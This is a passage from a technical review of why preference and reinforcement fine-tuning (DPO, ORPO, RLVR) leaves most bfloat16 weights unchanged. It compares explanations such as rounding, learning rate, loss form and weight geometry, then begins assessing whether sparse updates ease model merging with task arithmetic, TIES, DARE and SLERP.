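Zhu and colleagues did not include any DPO or ORPO models. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) has since compared several DPO models bit by bit with the models they were trained from, which is equivalent to the format-aware measure. Each comparison starts from the model just before that training stage, so the DPO figures again exclude changes made by SFT.

| Stage | Unchanged | Relative size of update |
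|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, DPO | 79% | 0.04% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 76% | 0.08% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 67% | 0.09% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 48% | 0.09% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 26% | 0.14% |
| Olmo 3 7B, SFT (two versions) | 1% | 15–16% |

The figure for Tülu 3 8B agrees with the stricter count in Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix. Across the models, the exact share ranges from a quarter to four-fifths, so 81% or 95% is not typical of DPO. The size of the update doesn't determine that share. DPO moved Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 1B almost equally far relative to their weights, but it changed 24% of the weights in Tülu and 52% in OLMo.

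Shiromani's 26% for Zephyr conflicts with the figure from Mukherjee and colleagues, who count only 7.7% of its weights as unchanged and use it as an example of a dense DPO update. Every weight that is identical bit for bit also passes their looser test, so their share should be at least 26%. The two studies probably compared different pairs of models. Shiromani started from Zephyr's SFT model. Mukherjee and colleagues don't name their starting model, and if it was the pretrained Mistral 7B, their figure also includes the changes made by SFT.

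No one appears to have applied the format-aware measure to ORPO. The best available figures come from the stricter measure in Mukherjee and colleagues' appendix, which gives 73.2% for Mistral-ORPO-beta and 50.4% for Mistral-ORPO-alpha. The same researchers trained both models from the same base, but the figures differ by about 23 points, which is too much to give a typical value for ORPO.

All these percentages describe the stored bfloat16 files. Shiromani's own DPO runs used a model with half a billion weights and kept those weights in a 32-bit format during training. In those runs, almost every weight changed.

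Other published figures measure different things. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, use a threshold of 0.000001, which misses a change to the next storable value only in weights below about 0.00024. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports a sparsity above 99.4%, but for a single step of reinforcement learning. Different steps change different weights, so the total grows over a whole run. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, report a sparsity of 91% to 95% for DPO. Before any training, they subtracted the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability from that of the chosen one and counted the entries near zero. Their figure does not directly measure how many stored weights later change.

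### Rank and layers

Mukherjee and colleagues also calculated the rank of each layer's update. For Tülu 3 8B after DPO, the rank averaged 99.8% of the maximum. They conclude that the changed weights, though few, span almost the full space that each matrix can represent. They don't report the rank for an ORPO model.

High rank is not very informative here, because a sparse update can reach it with very few changed weights. The sparse example above has full rank with only three, one in each row and column. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 4,096 changed weights can be enough for full rank, or 0.02% of the total. Rounding can also raise the rank. If it erased the six off-diagonal changes in the low-rank example, the stored update would match the sparse example, and its rank would rise from 1 to 3. Rank also counts a direction in which the update is tiny the same as one in which it is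 large.

In the DPO model, nearly every layer and type of matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream and hardly changed. Their weights tend to be larger than the others, and a bfloat16 weight near 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes, so smaller changes may not register.

### Overlap between runs

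If two training runs change the same weights, the starting model may determine which weights training changes. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice on Tülu 3 8B's SFT model with different random seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with the 36.7% expected if it had picked weights at random.

They repeated the test with different data, then with a different algorithm as well. In the last test, they compared a DPO model with one trained using PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps.

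| What differed | Share of run 1's changes also in run 2 | By chance | Share of run 2's changes also in run 1 | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The overlap is well above chance in every case. The researchers take this as a sign of a partly transferable subnetwork, meaning a subset of the model's weights that different runs tend to change.

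The chance figures assume that every weight is equally likely to change. This is doubtful in bfloat16, because a small weight needs a much smaller update than a large one before its stored value changes. Suppose half the weights each have a 66% chance of changing in any run, the other half have a 7% chance, and the two runs are otherwise independent. On average, 36.5% of the weights change in each run and the overlap is about 60%, almost exactly what the seed experiment found. Differences in weight size could therefore produce much of the overlap even if the weights that changed in both runs had no special role in the task. A better baseline would compare only weights of similar size.

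Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap with their format-aware measure, so the fixed threshold doesn't explain it. They compared five RLVR models that shared a starting point but differed in data and algorithm. In one middle layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. These chance figures also assume that every weight is equally likely to change. The changes also formed bands along rows and columns of the matrices.

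### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that DPO changes. They trained a model with DPO in the usual way and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero at every step for every weight that had not changed. Freezing those weights evidently did no harm, since the second model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the first, and its training loss was lower throughout.

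They make the stronger claim that the two runs arrive at nearly the same model, since 94.0% of the weights matched to within 0.00001. Most of that agreement is automatic, because the second run froze the weights that the first had left unchanged. If the first run left 81.4% unchanged, as in the released Tülu 3 8B, the frozen weights would account for 81.4 of the 94.0 points. The other 12.6 points would come from the 18.6% of weights that the second run could change, so about two-thirds of those would have matched.

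At a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. But this test can hardly fail, because DPO moves weights so little that the model before DPO would also match the model after it almost completely. Shiromani measured the size of Tülu 3 8B's DPO update at 0.084% of the size of its weights. If the weights have a root-mean-square value of 0.02, the root-mean-square change is about 0.000017, so at least 97% of the weights moved by less than 0.0001.

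The experiment also lacks a comparison with other subnetworks of the same size. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) made such a comparison for RLVR and found that randomly chosen subnetworks can also match full training, although sparser ones need higher learning rates. Good results from training a subnetwork alone therefore don't show that only those weights could have worked.

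## Why the weight updates look sparse

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why DPO leaves a large share of weights unchanged: training data to which the model already assigns high probability, the form of the DPO loss, the rounding of small changes in bfloat16, and the structure of the pretrained weights. Several of these can be true at once, because rounding hides a small change regardless of what made it small. Most of them do not easily explain the results for ORPO. Its loss is mostly an SFT term, yet training left about three-quarters of Mistral-ORPO-beta's weights unchanged.

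### Data the model already finds likely

Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs to change little when it trains on in-distribution data, meaning text it already finds likely. They include responses sampled from the current model, and also the data used for DPO when SFT on the same data has come first. In the toy model, SFT on a response with a probability of 0.3 gives that response's score a gradient of size 0.7. At a probability of 0.9, the gradient would be 0.1.

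Their main evidence compares SFT and DPO on both kinds of data:

| Model | Training | Data label | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | SFT on its own correct answers | in-distribution | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | the same, in repeated rounds | in-distribution | 69.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | in-distribution | 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | out-of-distribution | 6.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | out-of-distribution | 6.8% |
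| Zephyr 7B | DPO | out-of-distribution | 7.7% |

The top row shows that a plain SFT loss can leave most weights unchanged, so the effect doesn't require preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

The two dense DPO runs are much weaker evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues describe them as DPO without earlier SFT, but Zephyr went through SFT first. They don't name the starting model or learning rate for either run, and they report 6.8% for Zephyr in the text but for Llama in the table. The Llama figure also matches the figure for SFT alone. One would expect this if they had compared the pretrained model with a model that had gone through both SFT and DPO, since SFT's dense update would swamp DPO's small one. The 7.7% for Zephyr probably includes SFT's changes too, since Shiromani reports 26% for the DPO stage alone.

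The labels are based on the order of the training stages rather than on a measurement of how probable the responses were. Two of the paper's other runs also seem to contradict the idea that unfamiliar text causes dense updates. Both applied DPO to Tülu's SFT model for one pass over the data. With Tülu's preference data, 63.3% of the weights stayed the same. With mathematics answers from the PRIME project, which were presumably less familiar because that project trained a different model, 85.4% did. However, the PRIME run may also have had fewer training steps if its dataset was smaller.

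The number of steps probably matters in its own right. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the released Tülu 3 8B and 63.3% in Mukherjee and colleagues' run, which started from the same SFT model. Their run used batches of 32 pairs, and smaller batches mean more steps per pass. They also tracked a PRIME run and saw the unchanged share fall gradually before levelling off near 80%.

Piskorz and colleagues used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. In matched runs, they changed only whether the student or the teacher wrote the training answers. After 150 steps, 85% to 90% of the student's weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and 52% to 60% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. This is better evidence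 than a comparison of released models that differ in many ways, although distillation is not preference training.

ORPO also counts against the data explanation. Hong and colleagues skipped SFT and trained the pretrained Mistral 7B on responses from other models, so under that explanation the update should have been dense. Ordinary SFT on similar text usually changes most of the weights, so it is hard to explain the sparsity by saying that a pretrained model already assigns fairly high probability to fluent AI-written text.

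### The form of the DPO loss

Sasaki and Sato published a theory in October 2026 that derives sparse updates from DPO's loss. They start by treating the model as linear near its starting point. For pair i, let Φᵢ be β times the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected one's, both calculated before training. If training changes the weights by Δ, the gap between the pair's implicit rewards, called the margin, is approximately

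mᵢ ≈ Φᵢ · Δ

and the pair's loss is −log σ(Φᵢ · Δ). The approximation is good for small enough changes, but Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that it may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

DPO has now become logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier. Every push on the weights comes from one of the vectors Φᵢ, so under plain gradient descent with tiny steps

Δ = A₁Φ₁ + A₂Φ₂ + …

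Aᵢ is the gradient weight of pair i, σ(−mᵢ), summed over training. Once the pair's margin mᵢ is wide, its gradient weight is close to zero and Aᵢ almost stops growing.

If some update would rank every training pair correctly, an established result on logistic regression gives the direction that Δ approaches with unlimited training. Among updates of the same length, the one in this direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only pairs with that smallest margin contribute to the direction, and Sasaki and Sato call them support pairs.

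Suppose a model has two weights and three pairs, with Φ₁ = (1, 0), Φ₂ = (0, 1) and Φ₃ = (2, 2). The best direction is (0.71, 0.71), which gives margins of 0.71, 0.71 and 2.83. The first two pairs are support pairs because they have the smallest margin. Removing the third would not change the final direction.

Sasaki and Sato prove that the number of support pairs is at most λ/γ². Here γ is the smallest margin in the best direction, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the pairs' vectors. λ is large when many vectors point the same way. With 100 training pairs, they calculate that there are at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

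The other half of the theorem concerns the vectors themselves. Sasaki and Sato assume that each Φᵢ has at most s non-zero entries, far fewer than the number of weights. Their reason is that chosen and rejected responses often share tokens, particularly at the beginning, and the subtraction cancels the gradients from shared tokens. The final update then has at most

(number of support pairs) × s

non-zero entries, and every other weight stays where it was. To check the assumption, they sampled 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and counted the near-zero entries in a representative vector:

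| Model | DPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 91.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 94.8% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 90.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.1% | 13.6% |

### From small gradients to unchanged weights

Scale may explain much of the contrast in this table. Sasaki and Sato give no threshold for "near zero", and they multiply only the DPO vectors by β. If gradient entries follow a bell curve and a threshold counts 16% of them as near zero, multiplying every entry by a β of 0.1 would raise that share to 95% without any cancellation. For GPT-2, it would raise the share only from 4% to about 37%, so scale is unlikely to explain the whole contrast. Reporting both vectors without β, with entries measured relative to the typical entry in each vector, would show how much comes from cancellation.

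The two responses' gradients also rarely cancel to exactly zero. After the shared opening, they differ even where the responses use the same token, and each of these later tokens can affect almost any weight. If the shared opening contributes 0.5 to a weight's gradient for both responses, and the remainders contribute 0.02 and 0.03, the difference is −0.01, which is much smaller than 0.5 but still moves the weight.

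Under Adam it may move nearly as far as before, because Adam's rescaling makes up for a gradient that is always fifty times smaller. The theorem describes plain gradient descent, which lacks this rescaling.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, measured how much the optimiser matters in RLVR. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the simple scheme that multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. RMSProp adds Adam's rescaling but not its running average of gradients, known as momentum. They trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with each:

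| Optimiser | Rescales gradients | Momentum | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 91.3% |
| RMSProp | yes | no | 86.5% |
| SGD with momentum | no | yes | 99.99% |
| SGD | no | no | 99.99% |

The models' average scores on six benchmarks were similar, between 67% and 71%, so SGD learned despite changing very few weights. Momentum had no visible effect under SGD, so the difference in how many weights changed came from Adam's rescaling. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide. If DPO behaves the same way, Adam would prevent much of the sparsity that small gradients could produce.

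The theorem's limit can also be too loose to rule anything out. In the example with two weights, each support pair's vector has one non-zero entry, but both entries of the final direction (0.71, 0.71) are non-zero. For GPT-2 Small, 8.7% of a pair's entries are not near zero, so with 14 support pairs the limit is 122% of the model's weights. The same calculation for GPT-2 Medium gives 57%, but that is for only 100 training pairs, and a real dataset has tens of thousands. The update could still be sparse if the support pairs mostly used the same weights, but the theorem does not show that they do.

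Ordinary training also stops long before the limit that the theorem describes. Sasaki and Sato ranked 1,000 pairs by their values of A and measured the share held by the top tenth:

| Model | After 1 pass | After 3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2% | 43.8% |

An even spread would give 10%, so after one pass almost every pair still contributed about equally. Concentration on a few support pairs therefore can't explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found most weights unchanged in their own DPO models, which they trained for a single pass.

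Two further observations are evidence against explaining the sparsity by the loss alone. Sasaki and Sato don't count how many weights change in a trained model, and in Shiromani's small 32-bit DPO runs almost every weight changed. If the gradients had cancelled completely, the weights would have stayed the same whatever the number format. DPO also left 76% of Tülu 3 8B's weights unchanged but only 26% of Zephyr's, so something other than the loss must explain the difference.

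For ORPO, the theory predicts a dense update. With λ = 0.1 and a P of 0.5 for both responses, the training step follows 1.1 times the gradient of the chosen response's log P minus 0.1 times that of the rejected one's. If the responses have the same length, their shared opening keeps a net coefficient of 1.0, as under plain SFT. Hardly anything cancels, but most of Mistral-ORPO-beta's weights still stayed the same.

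### Rounding at low learning rates

According to the rounding explanation, nearly every weight receives a gradient. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* measured gradients and weights in five chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights during RLVR. At each step, about 99% of the gradient entries were nonzero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value. This undermines part of Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation of PRIME, in which 72% of the weights remained untouched throughout training, because a weight can receive a gradient and still keep the same stored value.

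A weight near 0.02 has to move by about 0.000061, half the bfloat16 spacing, before its stored value changes. When a weight's gradient stays roughly constant, each Adam step is about as large as the learning rate. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is common for DPO, the weight therefore needs about 122 steps in the same direction, compared with about 3 at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If the steps go up and down at random, the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The weight then needs about 15,000 (122²) steps at the lower rate and 9 at the higher one. Real training falls somewhere between this case and steps that all go in the same direction. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that the current gradient's cosine similarity with the running average of earlier gradients was 0.997 in an SFT run and −0.007 in an RLVR run. SFT steps therefore add up much more than RLVR steps do. The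 comparison didn't include DPO, which trains on fixed data like SFT but subtracts one response's gradient from another's.

How sparse the updates look also depends heavily on whether the program keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights. A master copy accumulates small changes until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 version. Without one, each small step rounds back to the old value, and a weight near 0.02 would never change at either learning rate. The RLVR study's rule of thumb is that, without a master copy, a step must exceed about 1/256 of a weight's size to change it. At the study's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, only weights smaller than about 0.0008 meet that condition, and between 95% and 98% of the weights in its five models are larger.

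Direct comparisons of number formats support this mechanism. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, with reinforcement learning and stored the same updates in different formats. They measured the share of weights that changed between successive transfers to the copies of the model that generate text:

| Format | Weights changed |
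|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit with finer spacing (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

These figures cover short intervals, so they don't give the total for a whole run. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared complete runs in *RL's Razor*. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed equally well and their updates were not sparse. Shiromani's small DPO runs showed the same result for preference training.

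Raising the learning rate should have a similar effect to using a finer format. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in RLVR, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they don't report percentages. In the RLVR study with five models, the share of unchanged weights started near 100% and fell as the learning rate rose from zero during the first 20 steps. Piskorz and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the unchanged share fell almost linearly, whether the student or the teacher had written the answers.

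The rule of thumb comes close to the measured percentages of unchanged weights. Suppose a model's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 and training keeps no master copy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, only weights with a magnitude below about 0.0026 can change, which leaves 90% unchanged, compared with a measured 85–90%. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the limit is 0.0128, which leaves 52% unchanged, compared with a measured 52–60%. The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on assumptions about how the student stored its weights.

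### The learning rates of published models

SFT runs normally use higher learning rates than DPO runs, so the contrast between them could come from the rate alone. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) describes 2 × 10⁻⁵ as the common choice for SFT, which is 40 times the DPO rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Piskorz and colleagues collected the rates behind several of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The table adds the ORPO rate from Hong and colleagues and the number of aligned steps needed to change a weight near 0.02:

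| Training stage | Peak learning rate | Aligned steps | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 122 | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 31 | 6–15% |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 | 6–15% |
| Mistral-ORPO-beta | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 76.9% |
| Eurus 2 7B, SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 6–15% |

Peak learning rate can't be the whole explanation for how many weights stay unchanged. It fits the DPO and SFT results, but ORPO used a higher learning rate than either Tülu SFT run and still left several times as many weights unchanged.

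The length of training may account for part of the gap, since small changes have more opportunity to accumulate over more steps. Mistral-ORPO-beta made one pass over roughly 61,000 pairs, which takes about 950 steps at a batch size of 64. With a master copy, however, a weight near 0.02 would need only eight steps in the same direction to show a change, or about 58 steps in random directions.

The result would be easier to explain if the ORPO run had trained without a master copy. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶, only weights smaller than about 0.002 could then change, however long the run lasted. This would also help explain why Mistral-ORPO-beta differs from Zephyr, which also descends from Mistral 7B but kept only 26% of its weights unchanged through DPO. This is a guess about how the ORPO run stored its weights, and repeating the run with and without a master copy would test it.

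Even then, the gap of more than 20 points between Mistral-ORPO-alpha and Mistral-ORPO-beta would remain unexplained. Both models used the same base model and the same loss, so the data or some difference in settings must have caused the gap.

A fairer comparison of SFT with DPO would use the same learning rate for both. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* comes close. It lowered the SFT learning rate for Mistral to 10⁻⁶ and got better models after the DPO stage. Counting the weights left unchanged by that SFT stage would show whether SFT updates are still dense when the steps are small.

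### The geometry of the pretrained weights

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but Zhu and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain why different runs change many of the same weights. They add that common RLVR software accumulates updates in 32-bit precision, so small changes in a consistent direction would eventually show up. Their three-gate theory describes what limits a step, where it goes and which changes become visible.

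The first gate limits the size of each step. In RLVR the model learns from responses it has just written, which keeps its new output probabilities close to the old ones. Let K be the KL divergence between the model before and after a step. For small steps, K is at least ½μ|Δ|², where μ measures how quickly the divergence grows as the weights move. Rearranging gives

|Δ| ≤ √(2K/μ)

With K = 0.00005 and μ = 1, the weights can move by at most 0.01 in total. Zhu and colleagues say this limit holds even without a KL penalty. Consistent with that, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of weights were unchanged with a KL penalty and gradient clipping, and 68.8% without them.

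The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. A weight matrix stretches inputs much more along some directions than others, and those it stretches most are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that changing these would alter the model's output sharply, so a step with a limited KL divergence mostly changes the weights along other directions. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest of the remaining changes.

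Zhu and colleagues' measurements of RLVR models fit this description. RLVR barely rotated the principal directions, whereas SFT rotated them much more. They also defined principal weights as the largest entries in a version of the matrix that keeps only its principal directions. RLVR changed fewer of these weights than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were initially small.

Rounding alone would produce part of this pattern, since small weights change more easily in bfloat16. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the principal weights that were also small, the overlap with the changed weights dropped further. Any small enough update would also barely rotate the principal directions, whatever kept it small, so the lack of rotation is not specific to their theory. By a standard result that they use themselves, the sine of the rotation angle is at most the size of the update divided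 by the gap between how much the weight matrix stretches the principal directions and how much it stretches the rest. With an update of size 0.01 and a gap of 1, the rotation is at most 0.6 degrees.

To test the role of the weights' geometry, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weight matrices in two layers of Qwen3 4B so that the model still computed the same function. In one of those layers they also reordered the attention heads. They then trained the model with RLVR and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

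The overlap vanished when the weights were rotated, which they consider strong causal evidence for geometry. This shows that the overlap depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, but a rotation also changes the sizes of individual weights. Turning the pair (0.03, 0.0001) by 45 degrees gives two weights of about 0.021. In bfloat16, a single step of 5 × 10⁻⁷ can change the smaller original weight but neither of the rotated ones. The overlap could therefore have vanished because the small weights were no longer in the same places. Measuring the size of each change in 32-bit precision, rather than only whether a weight changed, would distinguish the two explanations.

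For preference training, Zhu and colleagues examined one DPO model and one SimPO model, both based on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They did not examine ORPO. In both models, the principal directions again rotated little, and the weights that changed again tended not to be the principal ones. The argument for the first gate assumes that the current model generates the training responses, but DPO normally uses a fixed dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO on fixed data moved a model's output probabilities about as far as SFT did, and much further than reinforcement learning did. Something else would therefore have to keep DPO's steps small, most likely its low learning rate.

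### Which explanations fit together

The rounding explanation is compatible with the other three. The data, the loss and the pretrained geometry can all influence how far each weight moves, and the number format then determines which of those changes are lost to rounding. The evidence conflicts with the versions in which most weights receive no gradient. Dense gradients in RLVR contradict that reading of Mukherjee and colleagues' results, and dense 32-bit updates contradict Sasaki and Sato's inference that weights with near-zero gradients don't move.

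A weaker form of Sasaki and Sato's idea could still be correct. SFT gradients presumably share a large component that pushes every response towards the same general style. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient, which may remove much of that component and leave a remainder whose sign varies from pair to pair. Adam moves a weight very little when its gradient keeps changing sign, so more changes would stay below the rounding threshold. In-distribution data might make updates sparse in a similar way. Comparing the alignment of successive gradients in SFT and DPO at the same learning rate would test both ideas.

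Zhu and colleagues disagree with the five-model RLVR study about how much rounding explains. They think rounding amplifies a deeper bias in where updates go, while the study treats rounding and low learning rates as enough to explain the sparsity. The disagreement is partly a difference in question, since Zhu and colleagues address which weights change and the study addresses how many.

Most of the decisive experiments used RLVR, including the measurements of gradient density, the comparison of number formats on the same updates, the comparison of Adam with SGD, and the rotation test. For DPO, the best direct evidence is Shiromani's small model, in which nearly all the weights changed in 32-bit precision. That result and the low learning rates in published DPO runs make rounding the best-supported explanation for DPO's unchanged weights. For ORPO, the only evidence is counts from two finished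 models. Those models were trained with a high learning rate, so we can't assume the explanation for DPO also applies to ORPO.

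## Whether sparse updates make models easier to merge

Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, without further training. For example, a developer could train one copy of a model with DPO for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then merge the two. DPO models have merged fairly well in the few published tests, but the small size of DPO's updates explains this at least as well as their sparsity does. Tests of merging RLVR models, whose updates are also sparse, have had conflicting results.

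### Averaging weights and adding updates

Models normally have to share a starting point to be merged. Two networks trained from different random weights can learn similar neurons in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons. Fine-tuned copies of one model keep their neurons in the same order. In *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call this shared start the most important condition for merging.

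The simplest method averages each weight:

merged = (θ_A + θ_B) / 2

*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026)
 merged checkpoints from successive rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B using a weighted average, and learned how much each checkpoint should contribute. Each merged model became the reference model for the next round. The final model beat the SFT model in 68.4% of comparisons, against 63.0% when the weighting collapsed onto a single checkpoint. All the checkpoints came from one training run, so this doesn't show that models trained for different tasks merge well.

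Task arithmetic works with the updates, or task vectors, τ = θ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the shared starting model:

merged = θ₀ + α(τ_A + τ_B)

For two models, α = 0.5 is ordinary averaging, and α = 1 adds both updates in full. The difference matters when the updates touch different weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Update B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
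| Added | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Averaged | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Adding the updates keeps both at full size, while averaging halves each of them. If A and B had made identical changes, averaging would have kept those changes at full size and adding would have doubled them. The best α therefore depends on how much the updates have in common, and developers usually find it by testing.

### TIES, DARE and SLERP

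TIES is meant to remove conflicts between updates before merging them. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes the method as first setting all but the largest changes in each update to zero. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total.

Suppose A's update is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3, 0) and B's is (0.3, 0.05, −0.5, 0.1), and TIES keeps the half of each update's values that are largest in magnitude. That leaves (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0) and (0.3, 0, −0.5, 0). Both values for the first weight are positive, so TIES averages them to get 0.35. The values for the third weight have opposite signs and sum to −0.2, so TIES discards A's 0.3 and keeps B's −0.5. The merged update is (0.35, 0, −0.5, 0). In the earlier example, where the two updates change different weights, TIES without trimming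 would keep both in full.

DARE drops changes at random. With drop rate p, each change becomes

0 with probability p, or τ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p

If DARE drops each weight change with probability p = 0.5, a change of 0.1 becomes either 0 or 0.2, so its average stays at 0.1. Developers can then merge the models by averaging or with TIES.

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) moves along an arc between two models instead of a straight line. *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which merges models that rank search results, gives the formula as

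merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

where Ω is the angle between the two weight vectors and t sets the balance. For small angles this is almost ordinary averaging. If two unrelated updates each have 0.1% of the length of the original weights, the halfway coefficients are about 0.5000001 instead of 0.5.

### The argument from sparsity

TIES and DARE deliberately make updates sparse so that fewer of them collide. DPO's updates are often sparse already, which suggests an argument for easy merging:

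1. Each update changes few weights.
2. Updates for different tasks change different weights.
3. The updates therefore don't interfere with one another.
4. The merged model therefore keeps both skills.

The share of weights that an update changes depends on the model. DPO changed 74% of the stored weights in Zephyr, for example. If two updates each change that many, at least 48% of the model's weights must be changed by both.

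Rounding also complicates merging. If DPO moved a weight by one bfloat16 step and the weight is unchanged in the other model, their average lies halfway between two adjacent bfloat16 values. Saving the merged model in bfloat16 rounds the average to one of those values, which either keeps the whole change or erases it.

Separate training runs share more changed weights than chance predicts, which conflicts with the claim that updates change different weights. Wu and colleagues compared two models trained with RLVR from the same starting model, DeepScaleR on mathematics and DeepCoder on programming. Training changed 22.6% of the weights in DeepScaleR and 29.7% in DeepCoder. If the changed weights had been random, 6.7% of all weights would have changed in both models, but 18.5% did. That overlap includes more than four-fifths of the weights that changed in DeepScaleR.

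### Separate weights and separate behaviour

Two updates that change different weights can still interfere, because the effect of one weight can depend on the values of others. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. Update A raises the first to 1.5, and update B raises the second to 1.5. Each update alone multiplies the output by 1.5, but together they multiply it by 2.25.

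Two updates can change the same weights without interfering with each other's tasks. Suppose a model's output is the dot product of its two weights and its input, and that task A uses the input (1, 1) while task B uses (1, −1). The update (0.1, 0.1) raises A's output by 0.2 and leaves B's unchanged. The update (0.1, −0.1) does the reverse. Both updates change both weights, but their sum still raises each task's output by 0.2.

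The property that matters is weight disentanglement, which Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defined in 2023. In the form that Sasaki and Sato use, the output f of a disentangled model splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + α_Aτ_A + α_Bτ_B) = g_A(x; α_Aτ_A) + g_B(x; α_Bτ_B) + g₀(x)

The function g_A is zero for every input outside task A, g_B is zero for every input outside task B, and g₀ is zero for inputs from either task. On a prompt from task A, the merged model therefore gives the same output as if the developer had added only A's update. Counting changed weights can't show that this holds, because it concerns the model's behaviour.

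In Sasaki and Sato's linear approximation of DPO, adding A's update τ_A changes the margin on a preference pair from task B by about τ_A · Φ, where Φ is that pair's gradient vector. Disentanglement requires this dot product to be close to zero. Sparsity makes a small dot product more likely if the non-zero entries of τ_A and Φ fall in different places. The dot product can also be zero because terms of opposite sign cancel, as in the two-weight example.

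### Merging DPO and SFT models in GPT-2

Sasaki and Sato tested this on GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million). They multiplied the direction of the update for Anthropic's helpfulness data by the average gradient vector of a second dataset, either Anthropic's harmlessness data or UltraFeedback, and called the result interference. They also listed the 1% of weights with the largest average gradient entries for each dataset, then divided the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one.

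| Second dataset and model | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Top-1% overlap, SFT | Top-1% overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Harmlessness, Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| UltraFeedback, Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| UltraFeedback, Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

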